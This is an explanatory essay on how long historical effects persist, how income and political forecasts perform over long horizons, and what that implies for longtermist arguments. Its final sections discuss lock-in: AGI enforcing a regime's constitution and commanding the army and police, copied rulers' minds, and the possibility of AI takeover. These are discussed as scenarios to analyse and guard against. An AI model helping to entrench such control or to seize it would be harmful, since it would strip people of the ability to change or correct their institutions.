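Following a tradition can make sense even for people who don't know its purpose. Latin Americans have long boiled maize with limestone or ash, which prevents pellagra, a vitamin deficiency, though for most of that time nobody knew that it did. But a tradition is less likely to be useful if conditions have changed since it arose.

Giuliano and Nunn turn this idea into a model with two practices. The one that suits current conditions earns b, and the other loses b. In each generation there is a chance d that conditions are drawn afresh, with either practice equally likely to be the better one. People can pay a cost c to find out which is better, or copy a random member of the previous generation for free. Copying works well when most people have checked for themselves, and badly when most have copied. The two strategies pay equally when

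share who copy = (c − d × b) / (c × (1 − d))

With b = 10 and c = 4, 83 percent of people copy if d is 0.1, but only 36 percent do if d is 0.3. The share who copy also determines how fast an outdated practice disappears. If everyone followed the practice before conditions changed, about 40 percent (0.83⁵) still follow it after five generations in the stable society (d = 0.1), compared with less than 1 percent in the unstable one (d = 0.3). The share therefore plays the same role as r, the fraction of a gap that each generation passes on.

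When checking which practice is right takes more effort than it is worth, everyone copies others. This may help explain how hostility to Jews survived in towns where no Jews lived, since residents had little chance to find out that the stories they heard about Jews were false. Merchants in trading towns had more opportunity to learn this, and more to gain from it.

To test the model, Giuliano and Nunn measured how much average temperatures varied across 70 generations between 500 and 1900 in the places where each population's ancestors lived. Where this variation was one standard deviation greater, people today rate tradition 0.20 points lower on a six-point scale, about a third of the standard deviation across countries. Women's participation in the labor force also persisted less where ancestral climates were less stable. The slope linking participation in 1970 to participation in 2012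 is 0.66 for the country with the most stable ancestral climate and about zero for the one with the least stable, though the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 0.1 to 1.3. In the United States, women whose mothers came from countries with a less stable ancestral climate were less likely to marry someone of the same origin.

Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, checked the regressions on individuals and found several mismatches between the article and its computer code. For example, according to the article, people were matched to their ancestors by mother tongue, but the survey question was about the language they spoke at home. Immigrants who had given up their language could therefore have been matched to the wrong ancestors. In an earlier version of their paper, Bertoli and colleagues found that the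 corrected estimates were almost always smaller and not significant. In the published version, they say only that the relationship is "more nuanced".

Giuliano and Nunn (2024) reply in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, where they defend their choice of samples and report that their conclusions hold under the alternatives. But one result weakened considerably. When they dropped rural residents, as the critics proposed, climate no longer clearly predicted whether Native Americans spoke their traditional language. This is a harsh test, because it removed 65 percent of the main sample and Native Americans in cities may be unusual.

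The dispute has little bearing on the comparisons between countries, but their measure of climate variability is correlated with broad geography, as are many of the variables that Conley and Kelly retested. Climate varies more at higher latitudes and farther from large bodies of water. The theory is plausible and consistent with the weaker persistence in German trading towns, but the evidence that ancestral climate in particular affects persistence is moderate at best.

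### Events that left no trace

Researchers rarely study events that seem to have had no lasting effect, and Voth notes that few papers report a precisely estimated zero. Suppose researchers examine 100 past events, of which 10 still matter today. If their tests detect 80 percent of real effects and give false positives 5 percent of the time, they will find eight real effects and four or five false ones. If journals publish only significant results, readers will see 12 or 13 studies that report persistence and none that report an effect fading. Without studies of effects that faded, it is hard to tell what makes others last.

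This selection also hides fading. If every effect started at 0.5 standard deviations and studies could detect nothing below 0.1, an effect that kept 90 percent of its size each generation would become undetectable after about 15 generations, while one that kept 98 percent would remain detectable for about 80. The oldest effects in the literature would then mostly be unusually durable ones, and they could look as large as recent effects even if most effects faded quickly.

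A better approach is to choose cases without regard to what happened later. Bleakley and Lin did this by including river crossings where no town grew, and Jones and Olken did so by including failed assassinations. Abad and Maurer came close by studying forced labour across all of Peru, and found little lasting effect.

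## What each kind of process implies for prediction

Journals rarely publish studies of effects that faded, so readers of the persistence literature may expect history to predict the future better than it does. How well history predicts the future and how best to forecast both depend on the kind of process.

| Process | Best forecast | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent trend | Extend the trend | Whatever drives the trend stops |
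| Fading difference | Shrink the present gap towards the average | The original cause is still at work, or a new one appears |
| Path dependence | Watch early events closely, then back the leader | A rival's advantage outweighs the lead |
| Sensitivity to initial conditions | Forecast a few steps ahead, then give only a range | The range itself shifts |

Extending a trend is safest when the forecaster knows what drives it. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Most people who would become parents in those two decades were already alive in 1980, so the trend could hardly change direction quickly.

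Economic trends are less reliable, though some have lasted a long time. Danish income per head grew by 1.9 percent a year between 1890 and 1916. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) extended that rate for another 94 years and got $23,212 for 2010, only 1.3 percent below the actual $23,513. They chose Denmark knowing the result, and they warn against concluding that a country's past growth predicts its future growth. Denmark had been growing at close to the world's average rate, so assuming average growth would have given much the same forecast.

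In a path-dependent process, early information improves a forecast the most. In the urn model, the first ten draws remove on average 83 percent of the variance in the final share of red, and the next ninety remove only another 15 percent. After that, a forecaster should usually predict that the leader will stay ahead. Making that prediction too early is risky, since an early leader can still lose, as Betamax did to VHS despite a two-year head start.

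When small differences grow, measuring the starting conditions more precisely improves forecasts only a little. In the chaotic model, an error roughly doubles at each step, so measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only three or four steps. The forecaster can still describe the number's general behavior. Over a long run, it spends about 41 percent of its time below 0.1 or above 0.9, wherever it started.

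### Five centuries of national income

National income is a good test of the rule for fading differences. Income in 1500 accounts for about 20 percent of the variation between countries in 1998, which means a correlation of √0.20, or 0.45. If the correlation fell at a steady rate over those 498 years, its half-life would be

498 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.45 ≈ 430 years

The best guess would then be that a country four times as rich as the average today will have 3.3 times the average income in a century and twice the average in 430 years, assuming the overall spread of incomes stays the same.

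If the correlation between countries' past and present incomes decayed steadily, its half-life would be the same over any period. *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (Easterly, Kremer and colleagues, 1993) reports a correlation of 0.92 between countries' incomes in 1960 and 1988, which implies a half-life of about 230 years. For 28 countries with data back to 1870, the correlation between their income ranks in 1870 and 1988 was 0.82, which implies a half-life of about 410 years. The shorter half-life over the shorter period suggests that some income differences are temporary, caused by booms, wars or errors in the data, while others last much longer. However, the samples differ too much to be sure.

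*An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) estimates half-lives directly from incomes in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. Its 90 percent range is 78 to 502 years, so the figure of 430 years is plausible, though towards the slow end.

Random errors in the estimates for 1500 would make persistence look weaker than it was. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.8 with the true figures, the true correlation with 1998 is 0.56 and the half-life is about 590 years. An average rate also describes few countries well. Voth's *Persistence* gives the example of the Caribbean sugar islands, which were once among the most prosperous places on earth but later fell far behind.

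### Why income levels last and growth rates do not

A country's growth in one decade is a weak predictor of its growth in the next. Easterly and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between decades. Portugal, for example, grew at a decent rate from 1870 to 1899, shrank over the next thirty years, grew at an average rate until 1959 and then had one of the highest growth rates in the sample. Pritchett and Summers repeated the analysis with data up to 2010 and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.36 for neighbouring decades. When two decades separated the periods, the correlation was 0.15 or less.

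The contrast with income levels is mostly arithmetic. Suppose one country is ten times as rich as another, and the poorer one grows 2.5 percentage points faster for a decade. The ratio falls from 10 to 7.8. If the two countries then grow at the same rate, the ratio stays at 7.8 and the ranking is unchanged. The poorer country would have to grow 2.5 points faster for 93 years to catch up.

The same reasoning reproduces the correlation in levels. In the data of Easterly and colleagues, annual growth over a decade had a standard deviation across countries of about 2.5 percentage points, which adds up to about 0.25 in the logarithm of income. Suppose that log incomes start with a standard deviation of 1, and that each decade's growth is independent of the last. After 28 years the correlation with the starting levels would be

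1 / √(1 + 2.8 × 0.25²) = 0.92

This matches the figure they found for 1960 to 1988. Levels can therefore persist strongly even if growth does not persist at all.

Growth persists little from one decade to the next, even though its supposed causes are stable. Schooling, investment and similar characteristics have correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between decades. Luck is part of the explanation. In the 1980s, changes in export and import prices, wars, debt crises and foreign transfers accounted for slightly more of the variation in growth than the policy measures did.

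Easterly and colleagues consider two ways to fit these facts together. If stable characteristics set a country's growth rate, a correlation of one third between decades means that luck accounts for two thirds of the variance in a decade's growth. Over thirty years some of the luck averages out, but even perfect knowledge of the characteristics would explain only

(1/3) / (1/3 + (2/3)/3) = 60 percent

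of the variance. Alternatively, new technology may drive growth everywhere, while a country's characteristics determine how rich it is compared with the leaders. Growth rates would then differ only because some countries are catching up to the level their characteristics support and others are having good or bad luck.

Evidence from within countries leans towards the view that places are already near their own long-run income levels. Among Chinese and Colombian provinces, and among American states in the 1970s and 1980s, places that grew quickly in one period tended to grow more slowly in the next, as this view predicts. This also makes the persistence studies easier to interpret, because good institutions inherited from the colonial period might explain why a country is rich without giving any reason to expect it to grow faster than others in future.

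Pritchett and Summers estimate that about 0.3 of a country's lead over the average growth rate carries over to the next decade. If a country has been growing by 6 percent a year and the average is 2 percent, the forecast is 2 + 0.3 × 4, or 3.2 percent. They applied a version of this method to China, whose income per head had grown by 9.7 percent a year in the 2000s. At that pace, its economy would grow from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033. The method gave forecasts of 5.0 percent annual growth in the first decade and 3.3 percent in the second, which would bring the economy to $21 trillion.

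They do not treat a sharp slowdown as inevitable, and they deliberately leave out everything specific to China. But professional forecasters seem to err in the other direction, by expecting too much persistence. The International Monetary Fund's 2013 forecasts implied that countries would keep almost half of their past lead in growth over the next few years. In a comparable earlier period, countries kept only about a quarter.

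### Catching up since the 1990s

Income gaps between countries fade at varying speeds, and at times they have grown. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) found that incomes in rich and poor countries diverged by 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995, then converged by 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. At the later rate, the gaps would halve in about a century.

Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, also date the change to the 1990s, but they estimate slower convergence for 2000 to 2019, with a half-life of about 170 years. Most of the change came from faster growth in poorer countries, among both the strongest and the weakest performers. Growth disasters also became rarer. In the 1980s, 42 percent of low-income countries became poorer over the decade, compared with 16 percent in both the 2000s and the 2010s.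 But Kremer and colleagues found that leaving out the countries with growth disasters makes little difference to the recent trend. Middle-income countries have grown fastest.

A forecast of India's income relative to America's depends heavily on how fast the gap is assumed to close. American income per head was 17 times India's in 1950, nearly 30 times in 1990 and 9 times in 2017. The table shows the projected ratio in 2067 under three assumptions about how quickly the gap in log income halves.

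| Assumption | Half-life | US–India income ratio in 2067 |
|---|---|---|
| India keeps its pace of 1990–2017 | 43 years | 2.7 |
| Average pace of all countries, 2000–2019 | 170 years | 6.0 |
| Average pace of all countries, 1500–1998 | 430 years | 7.6 |

Because growth persists so weakly, 2.7 is probably too optimistic. The slowest rate also has a weakness, since it comes mainly from centuries when Europe and its offshoots were pulling away from everyone else.

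Of 20 supposed causes of growth that Kremer and colleagues could compare over time, including measures of policy, institutions and schooling, 17 had become more alike across countries. But many of these measures had stopped predicting growth. In 1985, a country with a political rights score one standard deviation better would typically grow 0.6 percentage points faster a year over the next decade. By 2005 the advantage was negligible. Across all the policy and institutional measures, the strength of the link with growth in 1985 barely predicted its strength in 2005. The links for investment, population growth and schooling were much more stable.

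Bad policies may matter less once few countries have disastrous ones. The earlier studies may also have fitted their formulas too closely to the countries and years in their data, a danger Kremer and colleagues acknowledge. Either way, a forecaster using the formulas of the 1990s would have made poor forecasts.

Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, attribute the findings to the lack of country fixed effects, which are separate terms for each country's own lasting characteristics. Adding these terms changes the regression from testing whether poor countries grow faster than rich ones to testing whether a country grows faster when it is poor by its own standards. Kremer and colleagues reply that the terms absorb the differences they want to study. Their comparison between poor and rich countries is more useful for predicting whether the world's income gaps will narrow. Acemoglu and Molina's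 objection applies more strongly to claims about why the gaps narrowed.

The catch-up may already have stalled. According to an unsigned article on the site Today in the Markets, income per head had essentially no relation to growth between 2015 and 2022, and poorer countries grew more slowly than richer ones from 2019. The pandemic distorted the last three of those years, so it is too early to call the convergence a passing episode. Patel and colleagues had warned against taking it for granted until its causes are known. *Growing Pains?*, a comment on the work of Kremer and colleagues, points out that inequality within countries rose at the same time, so we can infer little about individuals from catch-up between countries.

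### Why a real effect may predict very little

A historical effect can be highly significant and still be almost useless for prediction, because significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. The pogrom study, for example, found a standardised effect of 0.11, which is also Sevilla's average for natural experiments. If it is a simple correlation, it accounts for 0.11², or about 1 percent, of the variance. With 20,000 independent observations, it would still have a t-statistic of about 16.

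The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that, of two places, the one with the higher value of the predictor also has the higher outcome. Guessing would be right half the time. The conversion assumes that the predictor and the outcome both follow bell curves.

| Predictor and outcome | Correlation | Variance explained | Reduction in typical error | Chance of ranking two places correctly |
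|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical historical cause, modern outcome | 0.11 | 1% | 0.6% | 54% |
| Growth in one decade, growth in the next | 0.30 | 9% | 5% | 60% |
| Income in 1500, income in 1998 | 0.45 | 20% | 11% | 65% |
| Income in 1960, income in 1988 | 0.92 | 85% | 61% | 87% |

History improves a forecast even less when the forecaster knows current conditions. In the model of a fading difference, the next generation's gap depends only on this generation's gap and new shocks. If a Peruvian district is poor partly because of the mita, its current income already reflects that, so knowing about the mita does not improve the forecast. History helps when current figures are noisy or temporarily unusual, or when the old cause is still changing outcomes. The mita would be such a cause if its penalty had recently grown, as Agüero and Campanario found.

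An effect that explains little of the variance can still matter a great deal to the people affected. If half the children in Dell's region lived in mita districts, the estimated 6-percentage-point increase in stunting would account for only 0.4 percent of the variance in stunting, but it would mean one additional stunted child for every 17 children in those districts.

### Political forecasts scored after 25 years

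Good tests of long-range forecasting are rare because, as Open Philanthropy's review explains, researchers have to wait at least ten years for each result and many old forecasts are too vague to score. One of the few systematic tests began in 1988, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked another 34 people similar questions, and others about border changes and secessions. After the last period ended in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

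The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better. The table shows average Brier scores over all three periods. Its last column compares them with those of a forecaster who knew how often such changes would occur, but not where, and gave that frequency as the forecast every time.

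| Topic | Forecasters | Average score | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 56% |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 25% |
| Borders and secession | Specialists | 0.097 | 24% |
| Borders and secession | Others | 0.092 | 28% |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly better than other educated forecasters, while specialists in border conflicts were not. Errors also grew about two and a half times as fast per additional year for borders as for proliferation. This is probably because a nuclear programme takes many years and leaves signs that specialists can read, whereas a war or a political collapse can move a border suddenly. A follow-up analysis, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), found that in all three periods the proliferation specialists gave fewer false alarms for any given share of correct warnings.

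This is evidence against the view that sensitivity to small events makes all long-range political forecasting impossible. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and only four specialists took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997. All the successes on nuclear weapons concern India, Pakistan and North Korea, so the specialists' advantage might not hold for other countries.

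Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, especially for 25-year forecasts. Forecasters could also improve by calculating long-term probabilities from their short-term ones. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in the next five years and the risk stays the same, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Most people who gave a five-year probability of 10 percent or more raised it too little for the longer periods.

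Forecasts of rare disasters are harder to score. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave an average 5 percent chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13 percent. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. A single attack would have reversed the result, and we can't tell from 25 years without one which group judged the risk correctly.

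### Incomes a century from now

Economists who estimate the future cost of climate change need income forecasts for a hundred years or more, and Müller and colleagues built their model partly for this purpose. It treats each country's income as the sum of a worldwide component and the country's own gap from it, which fades slowly, and it lets incomes in groups of similar countries move together. Pooling the countries produced narrower forecast ranges than forecasting each country alone, but the ranges for individual countries a century ahead were still very wide.

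If each decade changes a country's log income, relative to the world average, by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard deviation after ten decades is 0.25 × √10, or 0.79. For a country with average income today, the 95 percent range a century later would then run from about a fifth of the world average to nearly five times it. A slow pull back towards the average would narrow this range somewhat. The range for absolute income is wider because world growth is also uncertain. A century of growth at 1 percent a year makes people 2.7 times as rich, while growth at 2 percent makes them 7.2 times as rich.

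Broad rankings are easier to predict. Müller and colleagues counted how often countries moved between quarters of the income distribution from 1960–88 to 1989–2017. If countries kept moving at that rate, one that is now in the poorest quarter would have more than a 75 percent chance of being in the poorer half 280 years later. That forecast repeats a single observed interval about ten times, so it is reliable only if countries keep changing places as slowly over the next three centuries as they did in the late twentieth.

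## Whether present choices can shape the far future

Some philosophers ask what present choices will do over thousands or millions of years. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of what people do today is its impact on the far future, mainly because so many people may live then. Even on their lowest estimate, 10¹⁴ future lives, cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a million lives.

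This reasoning fails if the effects *wash out*, that is, fade until they no longer make a predictable difference. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this happens with some decisions. They look for exceptions among persistent states, which are conditions the world would stay in for an extremely long time after entering them. Extinction is the clearest example. If it were the only one, people who care about the distant future should work on preventing extinction and judge everything else by its nearer effects.

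Whether values and institutions can persist is a practical question. The Forethought Foundation paid for Sevilla's review, *Persistence*, partly to help MacAskill decide whether to rely on persistence studies in *What We Owe the Future*.

### The case that effects wash out

Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that long-term benefits outweigh short-term ones in far fewer decisions than longtermists suppose. One reason is that large, lasting effects are improbable. For example, if an action's long-term effect followed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it would save more than fifty lives would be below one in a million.

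Thorstad uses persistence studies to argue that the odds usually do fall off quickly. Bombed cities in Japan and bombed districts in Vietnam soon resembled the rest of the country. Studies that report lasting effects, such as those on the plough, the slave trades and the medieval Church, are few and controversial. They also mostly concern events whose short-term effects were about as important as the long-term ones. The slave trades, for example, killed and enslaved millions of people, apart from any effect they may have had on trust in 2005.

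The point about short-term effects is the strongest of these. Thorstad's claim that persistence research has mostly found nothing is weaker, because most published studies report an effect. Conley and Kelly's retests made many of those effects uncertain but did not show that they were absent. The bombing studies are evidence of recovery, but from a shock that left property claims and expectations in place.

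Thorstad also argues that possible good and bad effects largely cancel out. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed Western history, but it is still hard to say whether for better or worse. Researchers have rarely tested forecasts more than 20 or 30 years ahead, and a forecast of how good the future will be has to cover health, education, population and much else. People can also choose only options they know about. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness on particular days might transform the world's future, but no donor could know which children or which days.

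Some decisions avoid these problems. Thorstad's example is the American programme that found about 95 percent of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, for $70 million. Astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and extinction is permanent. Assuming 10¹³ future lives and a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would end humanity, Thorstad puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life saved. That figure seems to leave out the chance of an impact, which is about one in 6,000 per century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000, well above the several thousand dollars it takes to save a life today. With a hundred times as many future lives, the cost falls to $420, so the comparison depends on how many people are likely to live in the future.

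In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney also see a gap between the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments support and a more expansive version. They reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

### A constant chance of being undone

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, turns the worry about fading into a model. Suppose an action makes it more likely that the world will be in some good state a thousand years from now. In every later year there is the same small chance, r, of an event that makes the action irrelevant. A catastrophe could destroy the good state, or the good state could have come about anyway, as abolition might have done without the British campaign. The probability that the action still matters after t years is

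e^(−rt)

and the expected duration of its effect is 1/r years. If the action raises the probability of the good state by p, and that state is worth v more per year than the alternative, then over a very long future

expected benefit = p × v / r

| Chance of being undone each year | Expected duration | Still matters after 1,000 years | Still matters after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.005% | practically 0% |
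| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 99% | 90% |

Making r ten times smaller makes the benefit ten times larger. If civilisation spreads through space at a steady speed, its resources grow roughly with the cube of time, and the same reduction in r can make the benefit up to 10,000 times larger.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing the risk of extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. The result depends on the yearly chance of a later event that would cancel the long-run effect of preventing extinction. On mostly pessimistic assumptions, and if people never settle other stars, reducing extinction risk does more good only if that chance is below about one in 83 million. If they do settle other stars, it has to be below about one in 7,400. More generous assumptions about how much the money achieves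 and how much value the solar system will hold raise the threshold without settlement to 0.6 percent.

Differences between countries, at least, seem to have faded much faster than the lower thresholds allow. Differences in national income since 1500 have an estimated half-life of 430 years, which corresponds to an r of 0.16 percent a year. At that rate, a fifth of a difference would remain after 1,000 years and about one ten-millionth after 10,000.

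But nobody knows what r will be, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that r is 1 percent a year and a 1 percent chance that it is 0.001 percent. The expected duration is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 100,000, or about 1,100 years, and over nine tenths of it comes from the unlikely case. Tarsney concludes that the case looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value. But it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people would hesitate to act on.

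### Why the future might change less than the past

Tarsney keeps r constant partly for simplicity and partly because new technology has so far brought new dangers. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues in effect that r could fall steeply, perhaps within decades. Past upheaval need not continue, he says, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. People who wanted to control the future died, could not fix their successors' values, and faced continual disruption, but technology might remove each of these limits.

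| What has kept societies changing | What might remove it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds, or much longer biological lives |
| Institutions drift from their founders' aims | AI that enforces a constitution |
| New generations have different values | Designing the preferences of AI systems, and perhaps of children |
| People change their minds | Technology for fixing one's own beliefs |
| Rivals conquer or outcompete a regime | A single dominant power, or defences nobody can overcome |
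| Inventions upset the existing order | Running out of important things to invent |

Most of this depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the army and police, and store copies in many places. Officials could reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Long-lived rulers could also preserve a regime. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, his copies could have filled the Politburo and the army. A regime that designed its citizens might not need surveillance, because it could make people who would never want to rebel.

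The usual term for such an outcome is *lock-in*. MacAskill's Forethought essay takes its definition from *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). A feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. A locked-in feature can keep changing, as with the urn with 80 red balls and 40 black ones, which is largely locked in by this definition although every draw still alters the mix. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values, and to build institutions that pursue them, for at least millions of years.

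MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control from humans. If so, the best possible forecast in 2100 of the long-run future's value would have a correlation of √(1/3), or 0.58, with its actual value. That is higher than the 0.45 correlation between national incomes in 1500 and 1998, even though the forecast would cover all of later history rather than five centuries.

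The figure of a third is a personal judgement, not the output of a model, and it depends heavily on when AGI arrives. In Forethought's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven improvement in AI, will begin within ten years.

### Whether anyone could hold on indefinitely

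Lock-in was a weak point in the argument before MacAskill's essay. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a Cold Takes post about the blog's own series on the importance of this century, calls the series' discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. Finnveden and colleagues later made the case for lock-in at length, but they mainly argue that it would be feasible, which does not make it likely.

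A reader of Forethought's summary objected that several immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values would keep fighting, so something like natural selection would continue. The Forethought essay has two possible answers. One power might dominate all the others, or defence might become so much easier than attack that no one could take anyone else's territory, especially across the distances between stars. But past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until attackers found a way round them. A stalemate would be permanent only if attackers had no new methods left to invent.

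MacAskill also argues that a regime would not need a permanent solution at the start. It might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. If the regime has a 10 percent chance of losing power in each period, its yearly risk falls as the periods get longer. But its chance of lasting ten periods (about 10,000 years) is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, and its chance of lasting twenty (about 10 million years) is 12 percent. Over more periods, the chance continues towards zero. If the risk per period instead halves each time (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on), the chance of lasting forever is about 81 percent.

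Rulers can therefore keep control indefinitely only if their risk of losing it falls so fast that the total risk over time stays small. Getting steadily better at holding power does not guarantee this. AI might make it possible by removing several causes of failure at once, but a single risk that did not shrink, such as conflict among the rulers, would prevent it.

### What centuries of regional data can say

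Persistence studies cannot settle whether this will happen. They work by comparing places, and a worldwide lock-in would leave no unaffected region to compare.

A few centuries of stability also cannot show that the yearly risk of failure is as low as the argument needs. An institution's survival for 500 years is reasonable evidence against a constant yearly risk above 0.6 percent, because at higher rates it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of lasting that long. Showing in the same way that the risk is below one in 7,400 would take about 22,000 years without a failure. About 45 societies that each lasted 500 years would also be enough, but only if they were independent of one another and were not chosen because they survived.

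The fading of past effects is equally limited evidence against lock-in, because it happened when everyone died and no one could design a successor. History is better evidence about why effects fade. The legacy of the medieval pogroms was missing in fast-growing German towns, and China changed course after Mao's death. Both cases fit MacAskill's view that the past has less influence as people die and populations turn over. China's experience is also a reason not to overestimate rulers, since even Mao's government could not keep the old elite's families down permanently.

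Historical rates of fading would matter most if lock-in came soon. A change in values made today would then have to survive only until that point. If each generation passes on nine tenths of the change, most of it would remain after 50 years. MacAskill suggests that the American founders could turn out to have made a change that survives until lock-in. The liberal values in their constitution have lasted over 250 years in modified form, and could last far longer if the United States built them into institutions that AI enforces.

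### Knowing which outcome is better

Making a lasting difference is useful as a goal only if people can tell which difference would be an improvement. Suppose an action would put the world in state A instead of state B for T years. With probability q, A is better by one unit a year, and otherwise it is worse by one unit. The expected gain is

T × (2q − 1)

If a choice has probability q of improving the future, and otherwise worsens it by the same amount, its expected gain is zero when q is exactly one half, however long the effect lasts. If q is 51 percent and the effect is worth one unit a year for a million years, the expected gain is 20,000 units. When an effect lasts that long, even slight knowledge of its direction can be very valuable, provided the knowledge is real.

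Thorstad argues that it often isn't, and that people should shrink such forecasts towards zero. In one version of this idea, the fraction of a forecast to keep is

1 / (1 + variance of the forecast's error / variance of the true effects)

If the error variance is 99 times the variance of the true effects, a forecast gain of 1,000 units should count as 10. Shrinking a forecast this way never turns a gain into a loss, so a large enough forecast gain can still outweigh short-term effects. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel goes further, arguing that no one can justifiably guess which actions are more likely to have good effects a billion or more years from now. On this view, even the claim that a nuclear war would probably be bad over such a period is unjustified.

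The problem of direction also applies to preventing extinction. MacAskill now thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he thinks there would be about an even chance of aliens settling this part of the universe. These estimates leave roughly a one-in-four chance that it would stay empty. Preventing extinction would then mainly determine who lives here, and its value would depend on how human civilisation compares with whatever replaced it.

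Preventing an AI takeover raises the same question, because the AI would probably build its own civilisation. MacAskill argues that people who are confident a human future would be better than that one cannot dismiss all other comparisons between futures as hopeless. He is right to ask for consistency, but a sceptic could achieve it by becoming less confident that the human future would be better.

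It is hard to say whether longer lives would improve the distant future, since they would keep tyrants alive as well as people who had learned from their mistakes. The case against a permanent world dictatorship is clearer. MacAskill argues that people who seize such power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator need never listen to an opposing argument. Preventing such a dictatorship would also benefit people alive now, so it would be worth doing even if it made no lasting difference to the far future.
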